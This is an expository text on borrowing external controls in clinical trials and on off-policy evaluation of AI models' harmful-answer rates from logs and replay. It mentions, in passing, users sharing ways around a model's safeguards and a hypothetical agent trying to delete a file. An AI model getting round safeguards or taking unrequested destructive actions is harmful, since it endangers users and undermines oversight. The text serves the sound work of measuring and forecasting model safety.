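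Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, showed that a similar trade-off affects every borrowing method. Because the external data already exist when the new trial begins, a rule that uses them still sorts the new trial's possible results into successes and failures, and borrowing only moves the boundary between the two. Many common problems have a known **uniformly most powerful** test, meaning that no other test with the same type I error rate has higher power at any true effect. If such a test exists for the trial's own data, a borrowing rule with the same error rate can at most match its power.

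They illustrate this with a single-arm trial of a cancer drug in 40 children, in which investigators want to show that more than 20% of patients respond. The most powerful test at the 5% level requires at least 13 responders, and a drug with a true response rate of 20% would pass it 4.3% of the time. In an earlier trial of the same drug, 12 of 40 adults responded. If the analyst borrows the adult results through a power prior at half weight, a robust mixture prior or a hierarchical model, 12 responding children are enough for success, and the type I error rate rises to 8.8%. With a power prior that sets its own weight from the data, 11 are enough, and the error rate is about 16%. To bring the rate back below 5%, the analyst has to demand a higher posterior probability that the drug works. With all of these methods, that raises the requirement back to 13 responders, so the adult data no longer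 affect the decision.

The result depends on there being a most powerful test, as there is for one-sided tests of a response rate or of a normal average with known variance. The argument extends to comparisons of two response rates, where a best test exists only among unbiased tests, meaning those at least as likely to declare an effect when there is one as when there is none. The result also requires the error rate to stay below its limit for every possible true control average, however implausible.

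Finally, the external data must be treated as fixed. If they are random draws from the same population as the concurrent controls, borrowing can raise power at a constant error rate, as unbiased pooling did in the example, where power rose from 81% to 90%. The 2.5% error rate there is an average over all the registry samples the analyst might have obtained. Once the analyst has a particular sample, the coming trial's error rate depends on it. If the 100 registry patients happened to score 0.1 below their population's average, the rate would be about 4.5% even without any systematic shift. If their average matched the population's exactly, the rate would be about 1.6%.

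Comparing power is also misleading when two tests have different error rates. In *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, a talk at a European Medicines Agency workshop, Kopp-Schneider (2025) proposed loosening the ordinary test until its error rate equals the worst-case rate of the borrowing method. In a hybrid trial where borrowing raised the worst-case error rate to 4.7%, an ordinary test had 86% power at that level and 78% at 2.5%. She concluded that borrowing in hybrid trials typically loses a little power by this standard.

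In the worked example, test-then-pool does worse in the same comparison. Its worst-case error rate is 10.4%, and its power is 89% when the external data are unbiased. Discarding the registry and running an ordinary test at the 10.4% level would give 94% power. However, the ordinary test would have a 10.4% error rate in every trial of a useless drug, while test-then-pool reaches that rate only at the most harmful shift.

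A randomization test is one way to keep strict control of the type I error rate while still using the external data. The analyst calculates the borrowed estimate, then recalculates it many times after reshuffling which of the trial's patients count as treated, leaving the external patients as controls throughout. The analyst counts the drug as effective if the real estimate is extreme among the reshuffled ones. Zhu and colleagues note that this limits the type I error rate whatever the bias in the external data, as long as the null hypothesis is that the drug affects no patient at all. However, the test may not gain power from the external data, and may lose power if those data are biased. Kopp-Schneider's result implies that it can have more power than an ordinary test only where no most powerful test exists.

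### The sweet spot

Borrowing can still improve both error rates at once if the historical and current controls are similar enough. Viele and colleagues call the range where this happens the "sweet spot". In their example, 65% of the historical patients responded. If the true response rate of the current controls is between about 61% and 67%, full pooling has higher power than analyzing the current trial alone and doesn't inflate the type I error rate.

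When the true control rate is below that range, the historical patients make the control treatment look better than it now is, so both useless and good drugs are less likely to pass. When the true rate is above the range, they make the control treatment look worse, and useless drugs pass too often. With full pooling, the type I error rate approaches 20% when the true control rate is 80%. In a single-arm trial that treats the historical rate of 65% as exact, the type I error rate exceeds 20% when the true rate is only 70%.

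In the worked example, full pooling is in its sweet spot when registry patients score between 0 and about 0.11 higher on average than the trial's controls. Below that range, the type I error rate exceeds 2.5%, and above it, power falls below the 81% the trial has on its own. The range is about as wide as the standard error of the concurrent control average (0.1), so the trial's data can't establish whether the difference falls inside it. Viele and colleagues' trial has the same problem, because a 95% confidence interval for the response rate of 200 controls is about 13 percentage points wide, roughly twice the width of the sweet spot.

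Investigators therefore have to use other knowledge to judge whether the true control rate is likely to fall in the sweet spot. Viele and colleagues argue for weighing the probability of a large drift as well as the damage it would do. If several large and relevant trials all found control rates near 65%, a true rate of 90% in the next trial would be surprising, and an error rate calculated for that case is a poor guide to the actual risk. They worry more about borrowing when treatment or patients are known to be changing. The argument is strongest when there are several past trials, because the spread of results among them is evidence about drift that a single registry can't provide.

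### Limits on learning the bias from the data

Dynamic borrowing is meant to avoid this judgment by using the data to set the discount. In *Supplementation of a clinical trial by historical control data*, Galwey (2016) follows Pocock in modeling the drift as a bias parameter with a variance, and points out that comparing the historical and new controls gives only a poor estimate of that variance. An analyst who makes no strong assumption about the variance may therefore gain little or nothing from the historical data, whether the gain is measured by error rates or by the posterior distribution of the treatment effect.

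In the worked example, if the two control groups differ by exactly 0.2, a 95% confidence interval for the true shift runs from −0.08 to 0.48. The data are consistent both with no drift, where full pooling is ideal, and with a drift of nearly half a standard deviation, where full pooling gives the wrong answer about half the time. Adding registry patients would barely narrow the interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 concurrent controls. Senn, Collignon and Schritz, in *Historical controls*, likewise stress the number of historical trials over the number of patients.

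Galwey recommends calculating the mean squared error of the estimate under a range of assumptions about the bias and comparing the results. Using historical trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, he found that different assumptions could lead to very different conclusions. His method does not establish which assumption is right, and he expects drug companies, regulators and others to disagree about how much to discount the historical data.

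Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, studied the limits on how well any method can combine an unbiased estimate from a randomized trial with a more precise estimate from observational data whose bias is unknown. Their **minimax** approach judges each method by its worst performance over all biases up to some limit.

The main trade-off is visible in the mean squared error of the control average in the worked example. Let s be the standard deviation of individual outcomes, n the number of concurrent controls, m the number of external ones and δ the shift. The mean squared error is s²/n without borrowing, and with full pooling it is

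s²/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² × δ²

As the registry grows, the first term, the chance error, shrinks, and the second, the squared bias, grows toward δ². With 100 patients in each group and a shift of 0.2, pooling reduces the chance error from 0.01 to 0.005 but adds a squared bias of 0.01, so the total error is 50% higher than without pooling. At a shift of 0.14, the total error is the same with or without pooling. With an unlimited registry, this happens at a shift of 0.1, the standard error of the concurrent control average.

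Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this threshold rule. If investigators know an upper limit on the bias, they should pool the observational and trial data when the limit is below the trial's standard error, and ignore the observational data when it is above. In large samples, no method can improve on this rule by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

They also construct an estimator that does nearly as well without knowing the limit. It shrinks the observed difference between the two estimates toward zero by a multiple of its standard error, then subtracts the remainder from the observational estimate as bias. If the difference is small, it shrinks to zero and the analyst pools as if there were no bias, but most of a large difference remains, so subtracting it removes most of the bias.

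Chen and colleagues prove that confidence intervals, by contrast, cannot in general adapt to an unknown bias. To keep its stated coverage, an interval must allow for every bias that the investigators have not ruled out in advance. A moderate bias is hard to distinguish from no bias using the trial's data, so the interval must stay wide even when the bias is zero. Unless investigators can confidently rule out a bias as large as the trial's standard error, external data can shorten a valid interval by at most a constant factor.

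In the worked example, the trial alone gives an interval of ±0.28 for the drug's effect. Investigators can protect a pooled interval by widening it by the largest bias the registry could cause. With 100 registry patients, the widened interval is shorter than the trial's own only if investigators can guarantee that the shift is below about 0.07. Even an unlimited registry raises that limit only to about 0.08. Claims of superiority and non-inferiority both depend on intervals, so an estimator that adapts well is not enough to justify either.

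### Choosing controls after their outcomes are known

Bias can arise even when every historical trial is suitable. Historical results are often public before a hybrid trial begins, so investigators may choose which trials to include after seeing their results. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026; preprint 2025) used simulations to measure the effect of such choices. In one example, three past trials had control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the last one, perhaps because its data are old, lowers the average control rate from 20% to 17.5% and makes a new drug look better.

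In their main simulation, Chiam and colleagues generated eight historical trials with 30 control patients each. The typical control response rate was 20%, and the true rates varied between trials, with about two-thirds falling between 16% and 25%. The new trial's control rate came from the same distribution, so the historical trials had no systematic bias. The new trial randomized 60 patients equally between drug and control, and a working drug raised the typical response rate to 40%. They analyzed the new trial with a robust meta-analytic-predictive prior that had 10% of its weight on the vague component. They ran each scenario 10,000 times and compared several ways of choosing the historical trials. They also repeated the simulation with typical control rates rising over time, from about 14% in the oldest trial toward 20% in the newest.

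| Historical trials used | Type I error rate | Power | Type I error rate with a time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 39% | 2.2% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 53% | 4.0% |
| All except the one with the highest response rate | 3.5% | 57% | 5.3% |
| Only those with response rates up to 20% | 5.3% | 61% | 6.5% |
| The subset that gives the highest power | 6.2% | 60% | 7.3% |

Using all eight trials raised power by 14 percentage points with little increase in the type I error rate. This is consistent with Kopp-Schneider's result, because the simulation generated new historical data in every run, from the same distribution as the new trial. Selecting trials by their outcomes added at most another 9 points of power, but the most selective method more than doubled the error rate. It also inflated the estimated effect of a working drug by up to 3 percentage points.

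Selection inflated error rates most when there were many small historical trials, because small trials produce more extreme results and a longer list offers more subsets to choose from. The inflation was smaller but still present with a new trial of 500 patients testing a smaller effect, where the two most selective methods had error rates of about 4.3%. Test-then-pool was also vulnerable. Dynamic methods can reduce the weight of the trials they are given, but they cannot restore trials that investigators left out.

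Chiam and colleagues also reanalyzed the secukinumab trial that borrowed placebo patients from eight earlier studies. In the trial, 14 of the 24 patients randomized to the drug responded, as did 1 of the 6 randomized to placebo. Without borrowing, the probability that the drug worked was 95.9%, short of the required 97.5%. Borrowing from all eight studies raised it to 99.4% and gave an estimated benefit of 34 percentage points. Borrowing only from the study that gave the highest power at the planning stage would have given an estimated benefit of 44 points.

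They recommend setting the search and eligibility criteria without using the historical outcomes, listing every candidate study with the reasons for any exclusions, and fixing the final set before the new trial starts. These steps give investigators less freedom in choosing studies, but those who already know the published results may still be influenced by them. Statistical adjustment cannot replace these steps because it can balance recorded patient characteristics but cannot correct for choosing studies by their outcomes.

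### Accepting a higher error rate on purpose

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the benefits of borrowing has to give up strict control of the type I error rate, but they don't conclude that investigators should stop borrowing. *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide in advance how much inflation to accept. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2024) developed a similar approach for single-arm trials, in which the inflation rises linearly with the amount of borrowing.

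Their method translates full Bayesian borrowing into the language of an ordinary test. For each possible average of the concurrent controls, the analyst finds the significance level κ at which a test without borrowing would reach the same decision as the Bayesian analysis. The analyst then limits that level:

κ* = max(min(κ, upper limit), lower limit)

As an illustration, Calderazzo and colleagues keep the significance level κ* between 1% and 7.5%. The final decision comes from an ordinary comparison of the trial's two groups at that level, so the type I error rate never exceeds 7.5%, however large the drift. The lower limit restricts the loss of power when the external patients did better than the concurrent ones.

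In the worked example, when the two control groups have the same average, the significance level is 4.5%. The analyst accepts weaker evidence from the trial because its control average matches the registry's. If the concurrent controls score 0.2 higher than the registry patients, full borrowing would imply a level of 16%, but the upper limit reduces it to 7.5%. If they score 0.2 lower, full borrowing would imply 0.8%, and the lower limit raises it to 1%. A second version of the method gradually returns the level to 2.5% as the disagreement grows. In the paper's illustration, this version discards the external data once the control averages differ by four standard errors.

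Calderazzo and colleagues tested their method in simulated trials with up to 100 patients per group and external data worth half a control group. Under full borrowing, the type I error rate rose to 100% as the drift grew. A robust mixture prior reduced the inflation at first, but its error rate started to rise again when the drift was very large. The new method stayed within its limits by construction. Its main advantage over other dynamic methods is that investigators know the maximum error rate in advance without running simulations. The choice of 7.5% is still a judgment about how much to trust the external data.

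Many Bayesian statisticians would object to strict control because it requires a low error rate at every conceivable control average, including values that past evidence makes very unlikely. Calderazzo and colleagues show that if the true control average varies as the prior describes, full borrowing has an average type I error rate of exactly 2.5% and higher average power than a test without borrowing. On this view, investigators should ask whether the prior is sound, and a sound prior improves decisions about good and useless drugs alike. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods allows for this view. According to Zhu and colleagues, it distinguishes designs that control the type I error rate from designs that rely directly on posterior probabilities, and it calls for simulations of the latter under a range of priors and drifts.

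The reply is correct given its assumptions, but a sound prior has to include uncertainty about hidden bias. Suppose that registries like the one in the example drift by varying amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst who ignores this drift and pools fully has an average error rate of about 6%. An analyst who allows for it with Pocock's formula counts the 100 registry patients as 20. The average error rate is then 2.5%, as intended, but power is only 84%, compared with 81% without borrowing and the 90% that full pooling appeared to give. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the registry patients count as 50 and power is 87%.

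These figures also assume that drift is equally likely in either direction. Historical patients often do worse than trial controls, so a prior centered on zero may be wrong. If registry patients consistently do 0.2 worse, the analyst who counts them as 20 patients has an error rate of about 4%, which is far below 12.6% but above the nominal 2.5%.

The Bayesian argument is therefore convincing when investigators have outside evidence about the size of the drift, such as a series of similar trials with similar control results, but weak when they have only one external source and no record of an important cause of the outcome. In that case, the prior for the bias is mostly an opinion, and as Galwey argued, the trial's own data can do little to correct it.

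### Tipping points, E-values and negative controls

An analyst who doesn't know the bias can still run a **tipping-point analysis**, the sensitivity analysis that Zhu and colleagues recommend for single-arm trials. The tipping point is the smallest assumed bias that brings zero into the confidence interval.

If the pooled analysis in the worked example gives an estimated effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.122, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.64, and the result loses significance once the bias in the effect reaches 0.16. Registry patients make up half of the pooled control group, so their scores would have to shift by 0.32 to produce this bias. Clinicians can then discuss whether unrecorded frailty, or better care since the registry closed, could plausibly shift scores by about a third of a standard deviation.

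The tipping point also shows how much a conclusion depends on external data. If 1,000 registry patients had produced the same estimate of 0.4, the confidence interval would be narrower, but a shift of only 0.21 would overturn the result. In a single-arm trial with 100 treated patients and 100 registry patients, a shift of 0.12 would be enough. A shift of 0.2, as in the original example, would overturn the single-arm result but neither pooled result.

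A shift below the tipping point can still bias the estimate. With a shift of 0.2, the pooled estimate of 0.4 would fall to 0.3 after correction, though it would remain significant. The analysis also cannot determine the actual size of the bias. Investigators should set the range of plausible biases before seeing the result, because afterward they could easily dismiss any shift beyond the tipping point as implausible.

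The **E-value**, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses the same idea in terms of an unmeasured confounder. It is the minimum strength of association that the confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the observed effect. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If registry patients die twice as often as patients in a single-arm trial, the risk ratio R is 2 and the E-value is 3.4. Frailty could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common in the registry as in the trial and also multiplied the risk of death by 3.4. If either ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Clinicians can compare the E-value with the effects of known risk factors, but several weaker confounders may act together, and something else, such as a change in how doctors diagnose the disease, may account for part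 of the difference.

**Negative controls** can provide direct evidence of hidden bias. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder would. For example, a new cholesterol drug should have no effect on broken hips, whereas frailty makes them more likely. If registry patients break their hips more often than the treated patients, even after adjustment for age and other recorded characteristics, the registry patients are probably frailer, and their higher rate of heart attacks may have the same cause. If the rates are equal, frailty is less likely to be the explanation, provided there were enough fractures to reveal a difference. The comparison cannot detect a cause of heart attacks that does not also affect the risk of a broken hip.

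## Estimating AI behavior from logs with unrecorded causes

**Off-policy evaluation** uses records of decisions made under one rule, the logging policy, to estimate how a different rule, the **target policy**, would have performed. A policy is any rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that logging probabilities correspond to the treatment propensities of medical statistics and warns that "off-policy" means only that the two rules differ. A causal conclusion needs further assumptions about how the log was produced.

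### Reweighting and outcome models

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, consider a log of n cases, each with a context x, an action a and an outcome r. For a chatbot, the context is whatever the company recorded about the request, and the action is the version that answered. The outcome is 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if not. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy chose action a in context x, and ν(a|x) the same probability under the target policy. The inverse propensity score estimate of the target policy's average outcome is

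V_IPS = (1/n) Σ [ν(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

A logged case gets more weight if the target policy would take the recorded action more often than the logging policy did. Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations, half from businesses and half from consumers. A random router sent 80% of the business conversations and 20% of the consumer conversations to the new version. The new version gave harmful answers in 20 of its 40,000 business conversations and 40 of its 10,000 consumer conversations, a raw rate of 12 per 10,000 overall.

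The company wants to know what the rate of harmful answers would be if the new version handled everything. Each harmful business answer gets a weight of 1/0.8 and each harmful consumer answer a weight of 1/0.2, so the 20 business answers count as 25 and the 40 consumer answers count as 200. The estimate is 225 in 100,000, or 22.5 per 10,000. The raw rate was much lower because the new version had mostly served the safer customers.

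The **direct method** instead fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome, and averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

V_DM = (1/n) Σ r̂(x, ν), where r̂(x, ν) = Σₐ ν(a|x) × r̂(x, a)

If the model predicts the right rate for businesses but 30 harmful answers per 10,000 for consumers instead of 40, the estimate is 17.5. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and adds a reweighted correction for its mistakes:

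V_DR = (1/n) Σ { r̂(x, ν) + [ν(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × (r − r̂(x, a)) }

The new version gave 10 more harmful answers to consumers than this model predicted. At a weight of 5 each, they add 5 per 10,000 to the estimate and bring it to the correct 22.5. The doubly robust estimate also stays correct when only the weights are wrong. If the company wrongly believes that the router sent 25% of consumers to the new version, reweighting alone gives 18.5, but the doubly robust estimate with a correct outcome model still gives 22.5. If the outcome model and the weights are both wrong, it gives 21.5. Its bias is an average of the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are small.

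Reweighting makes estimates noisier. The reweighted estimate of 22.5 has a standard error of about 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the raw rate. If the router had sent only 2% of consumers to the new version, about four harmful consumer answers would each have a weight of 50, and the standard error would be about 10.

The choice of logging policy therefore affects how accurate the estimate is. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 recommendations, in which the target policy, the one being evaluated, chose among the ten best. Logging 1,000 cases under a policy that favored promising recommendations gave as accurate an estimate as logging 100,000 under uniform random choice. The most efficient logging policy chooses each action in proportion to its probability under the target policy times the square root of its success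 rate. For a streaming service, this means showing people more of what they like. If the measured outcome is harm, the same formula favors the actions most likely to hurt users, so a company can't follow it without limits.

The weights become unusable when the action is the text of an answer. Suppose a new model gives each of the 300 tokens (word fragments) in a logged answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did. The answer's weight, which is the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, is then more than two million. Analysts can avoid this by treating the model version as the action, or by using replay.

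### What the log must contain

These estimates require the log to record every confounder, so that among cases with the same recorded context, the choice of action is unrelated to how the case would have turned out. They also require **overlap**, meaning that in each context the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy might take. If the router never sent medical questions to the new version, reweighting the log cannot show how that version would have answered them.

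The log must also be correct. Suppose the new version sometimes times out and the old one answers instead. If the log records those answers as the new version's, or lists the router's intended probabilities without accounting for the timeouts, the estimate will be wrong. Reviewers must have judged both versions by the same standard. Finally, one user's outcome must not depend on which version other users received. This condition would fail if users of one version found a way around its safeguards and shared it with users of the other.

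Analysts can detect a lack of overlap by looking for empty categories, and engineers can audit the logging software. But as *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) emphasizes, no analysis of the log can verify that it contains every confounder, because the outcomes of the actions not taken are missing.

### Three kinds of log

Some logs rely on this unverifiable assumption more than others. In the best logs, the company assigned versions at random and recorded the probability for each case. Douglas and colleagues point out that such a log satisfies the assumption by construction, because only the designer's random draw determines the action in a given context.

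Recorded assignment probabilities are useful even when the logs omit a cause of harm. Suppose two versions are identical, and the company sends the new one 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in the second. Meanwhile, a new trick for eliciting harmful answers spreads, and both versions' harm rates rise from 1 to 3 per 10,000 conversations. Pooled over two equally busy weeks, the new version's rate is 2.8 and the old version's is 1.2. Weighting each conversation by the inverse of its assignment probability gives 2 for both.

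Language models normally draw each answer at random from many possible ones. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a way to use this randomness. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to know whether factual answers keep users engaged. Users who want help with homework get more factual answers and also stay longer, so the type of question is a confounder. For each answer shown, the company logs a second answer that the model could have given, along with the relative probability of the two. Both answer the same question from the same user, and which one was shown was random, so the method can estimate the effect even when the log omits the user's traits. That estimate includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany facts in the deployed model's answers. The method can't evaluate a new model that would write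 answers the deployed one never produces.

In a second kind of log, users, staff or an opaque router chose the version. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Programmers may likewise choose a coding assistant based on the difficulty of the task, which also affects whether the code works. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) notes that automated policies at technology firms also depend on information that the firms do not log. If a vendor's router reads each request and sends the difficult ones to a stronger model, difficulty is an unmeasured confounder for a customer who logs only the account type.

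The third kind of log comes from a company switching all its users from one version to the next on a set date. The old version's records are the historical control. Because only one version was running on any given day, no reweighting can separate the effect of the version from everything else that changed. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes one such change, a natural drift in what users ask after a model's release.

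The drift can be large compared with the effect of a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked misbehavior rates across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, except in the categories that varied most, where it was smaller. Some of the variation came from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives a model. These updates can coincide with a new release, which makes it harder to attribute a change to the model.

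### Two identical models

An invented example shows how badly a log of the second or third kind can mislead. Two models are identical. Each gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 100 risky ones. Risky requests make up 10% of the old model's traffic but only 2% of the new model's, perhaps because users bent on misuse have stayed with the model they know. The harm rates per 10,000 requests are

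old model: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 100 = 10.9

new model: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98

The new model seems to have reduced harm by 73%. If it were twice as harmful as the old model on both kinds of request, its rate would be 5.96 and it would still look 45% safer. It would have to be 3.7 times as harmful for the apparent improvement to vanish.

The bias is the difference in the share of risky requests times the difference in risk between the two kinds:

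(0.10 − 0.02) × (100 − 1) = 7.92 per 10,000

More data does not reduce the bias from an unrecorded cause. With a million requests to each model, the counts would be about 1,090 and 298, a gap of more than 20 standard errors even though the models are identical.

If the log records the kind of each request, the gap is a covariate shift, and the analyst can remove it by comparing the models within each kind. If it doesn't, the analyst can't distinguish this case from one in which the traffic stayed the same and the new model really is 73% safer.

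An imperfect record helps less than one might expect. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of risky requests and 5% of ordinary ones, and the company compares the models separately on flagged and unflagged requests, weighted to the old model's traffic. The new model still looks 59% safer. Because ordinary requests are so common, many flagged requests are false alarms, especially for the new model. Only 25% of its flagged requests are risky, compared with about 64% of the old model's.

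### Replay

The error in the two-model example disappears if both models answer the same requests, as they do in replay. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of replies that an automatic grader marks as misbehavior is the forecast for the new model.

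Replay removes confounding in who received which model, because the analyst chooses the model for each request. If replayed on the old model's traffic, the two identical models would each have a harm rate of 10.9 per 10,000, and a model twice as harmful would have a rate of 21.8. A company can run a stored request again with a different model, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to the exact starting point and try the other drug.

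Replay can compare the two models correctly and still forecast the new model's harm rate poorly. If risky requests make up only 2% of the new model's traffic after release, its harm rate will be 2.98, not the 10.9 that replay predicted. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the things that can change it. New abilities are harder to account for, because old logs contain few requests for things the old model could not do.

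Replay also requires the complete input. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the log contains everything that affected the model's answer, such as retrieved documents. If a chatbot's answers depend on stored memories of the user and the log omits them, replay will give the new model a different input than it would get in use.

Jin and Syrgkanis separate generating an answer from scoring it. Replay solves the problem of generation but not always that of scoring. A grader can judge whether a text contains instructions for making a poison, but it can't observe whether a user would have followed them. If the company predicts users' reactions from past ratings in the log, it reintroduces the confounding, because users who chose a model may rate the same text differently from those who didn't.

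Conversations of several turns pose another difficulty because the logged user was reacting to the old model. If that model refused a request, the user may have rephrased it more innocently, but the new model might have complied at once or refused in a way that ended the conversation. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests models both with a simulated user who responds to them and with user turns reused from another model's conversations. Reusing turns changed the results substantially, in both directions, so a model's score depended partly on which model the turns came from. Williams and colleagues replay only the next reply, which avoids mismatched later turns but omits what users would do after it. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

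Agents are harder to replay because they act through tools as well as writing answers. If the old agent read a file and the new one tries to delete it, the log contains no result for the deletion. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the company is trying to predict. One alternative is to simulate the tools. In tests of customer-service agents, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) used synthetic responses in place of tools that change data. It acknowledges that this leaves lasting changes and side effects untested.

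Another option is to save the whole environment. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores a snapshot from the moment of a decision and lets the agent continue from a different action. The snapshot also preserves what the agent couldn't see, so nobody has to reconstruct it from text. This works for a software sandbox, but a company can't snapshot its customers or the wider internet.

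Replay can also miss rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. The company can oversample the requests most likely to cause failures and then reweight the results, but this can help only if it can tell which requests those are.

### Bounds on the strength of an unrecorded cause

Replay can't measure some outcomes, such as what users did afterward or an action in the world that nobody can safely repeat. The analyst then has only the logged outcomes and has to allow for an unrecorded cause. A **sensitivity model** does this by setting a limit on how strongly that cause could have influenced the choice of action.

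Kallus and Zhou use one called the marginal sensitivity model. Let ẽ be the probability of the logged action given the recorded context, and e the true probability, which may also depend on unrecorded causes. The model assumes that the odds implied by the two differ by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the log contains every confounder. If Γ is 2, unrecorded causes may have doubled or halved the odds of the action in any single case. The correct weight for a case, 1/e, then lies between

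1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ × (1/ẽ − 1)

The analyst tries every set of weights within these limits and reports the worst result.

Suppose each model in the two-model example handled half of all requests, so that ẽ is 1/2 and the usual weight is 2. With Γ = 1.5, the true weights lie between 1.67 and 2.5. In the worst case for the new model, its harmful answers get the largest weight and its harmless ones the smallest, which raises its rate from 2.98 to 4.47. The opposite choice lowers the old model's rate from 10.9 to 7.27. Because 4.47 is still below 7.27, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the new model is safer even after allowing for hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, the limits are 5.96 and 5.45, so the two models' ranges overlap and the analyst could no longer draw that conclusion.

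The correct value of Γ for this log is 5, because risky requests went to the old model five times as often as to the new one, while requests overall were evenly split. The analyst cannot learn this from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest calibrating Γ against recorded variables. For example, if account type changed the odds of getting the new model by a factor of 1.5, the analyst might assume that no unrecorded cause changed them by more. That assumption may hold for minor causes, but a user's intent could easily matter more than anything the company recorded.

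Kallus and Zhou use the bounds to choose policies as well as evaluate them. They start from a baseline, such as current medical practice, and depart from it only where the evidence of improvement holds under every pattern of confounding that Γ allows. They prove that, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline if Γ is large enough. Later methods, including those in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), give explicit formulas for the worst case and use the data more efficiently, but someone must still choose Γ.

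### Long sequences of decisions

The bounds become much weaker when a case involves many decisions. Off-policy evaluation of a sequence multiplies the ratios for all its steps, so small errors at each step can compound. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect. A hidden coin flip decides whether the outcome is good or bad and slightly influences every action.

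Suppose staff approve or reject each step of an agent's work. Half the tasks are easy, and easy tasks always succeed. Staff can tell which tasks are easy but do not record this. They approve each step with a probability of 55% if the task is easy and 45% if it is hard, which corresponds to Γ = 1.5. Approval does not affect success. The table shows the success rates an analyst would estimate from an unlimited log.

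| Steps in the task | Always approve | Always reject | True rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden causes can influence every decision. The problem arises when the people or systems choosing the actions act on information that the log omits. If an agent chose every action itself and the log contains everything it received, this kind of confounding does not occur.

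The bounds remain informative if a hidden cause affects only one decision and the analyst knows which one. Namkoong and colleagues simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses influenced the doctors' first decision about antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5. Later decisions depended on recorded measurements. A simple bound on the benefit of early antibiotics stopped supporting the correct conclusion at Γ = 1.75. A more precise bound, which also requires the hidden cause to fit the observed outcomes, supported it up to Γ = 5.6. Even with this bound, estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions because few logged patients had followed the whole treatment plan being evaluated.

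### Proxy variables

A log may omit a confounder but record variables related to it. **Proxy methods** use two such variables, called proxies. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) states that, given the recorded context and the confounder, one proxy must be independent of the choice of action and the other must be independent of the outcome.

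In the two-model example, the first proxy could be the classifier's flag on the request. The second could be whether the user had received an earlier warning for misuse. Suppose that among warned users of the old model, the classifier flags 27.5% of requests and the harm rate is 30.7 per 10,000. Among the model's other users, it flags 8.75% and the rate is 5.95. The analyst looks for a **bridge function**, which here consists of one number h₁ for flagged requests and another h₀ for unflagged ones, whose average matches the harm rate in both groups:

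0.275 h₁ + 0.725 h₀ = 30.7

0.0875 h₁ + 0.9125 h₀ = 5.95

The solution is h₁ = 126.4 and h₀ = −5.6. These are scores that correct for the classifier's mistakes, not harm rates, so one can be negative. If each model handled half of the requests, the classifier flagged 9.5% of all requests, and the average score is 0.095 × 126.4 − 0.905 × 5.6 = 6.94, which is the old model's true harm rate on the combined traffic. The same calculation for the new model also gives 6.94, so the apparent improvement disappears even though nobody recorded which requests were risky.

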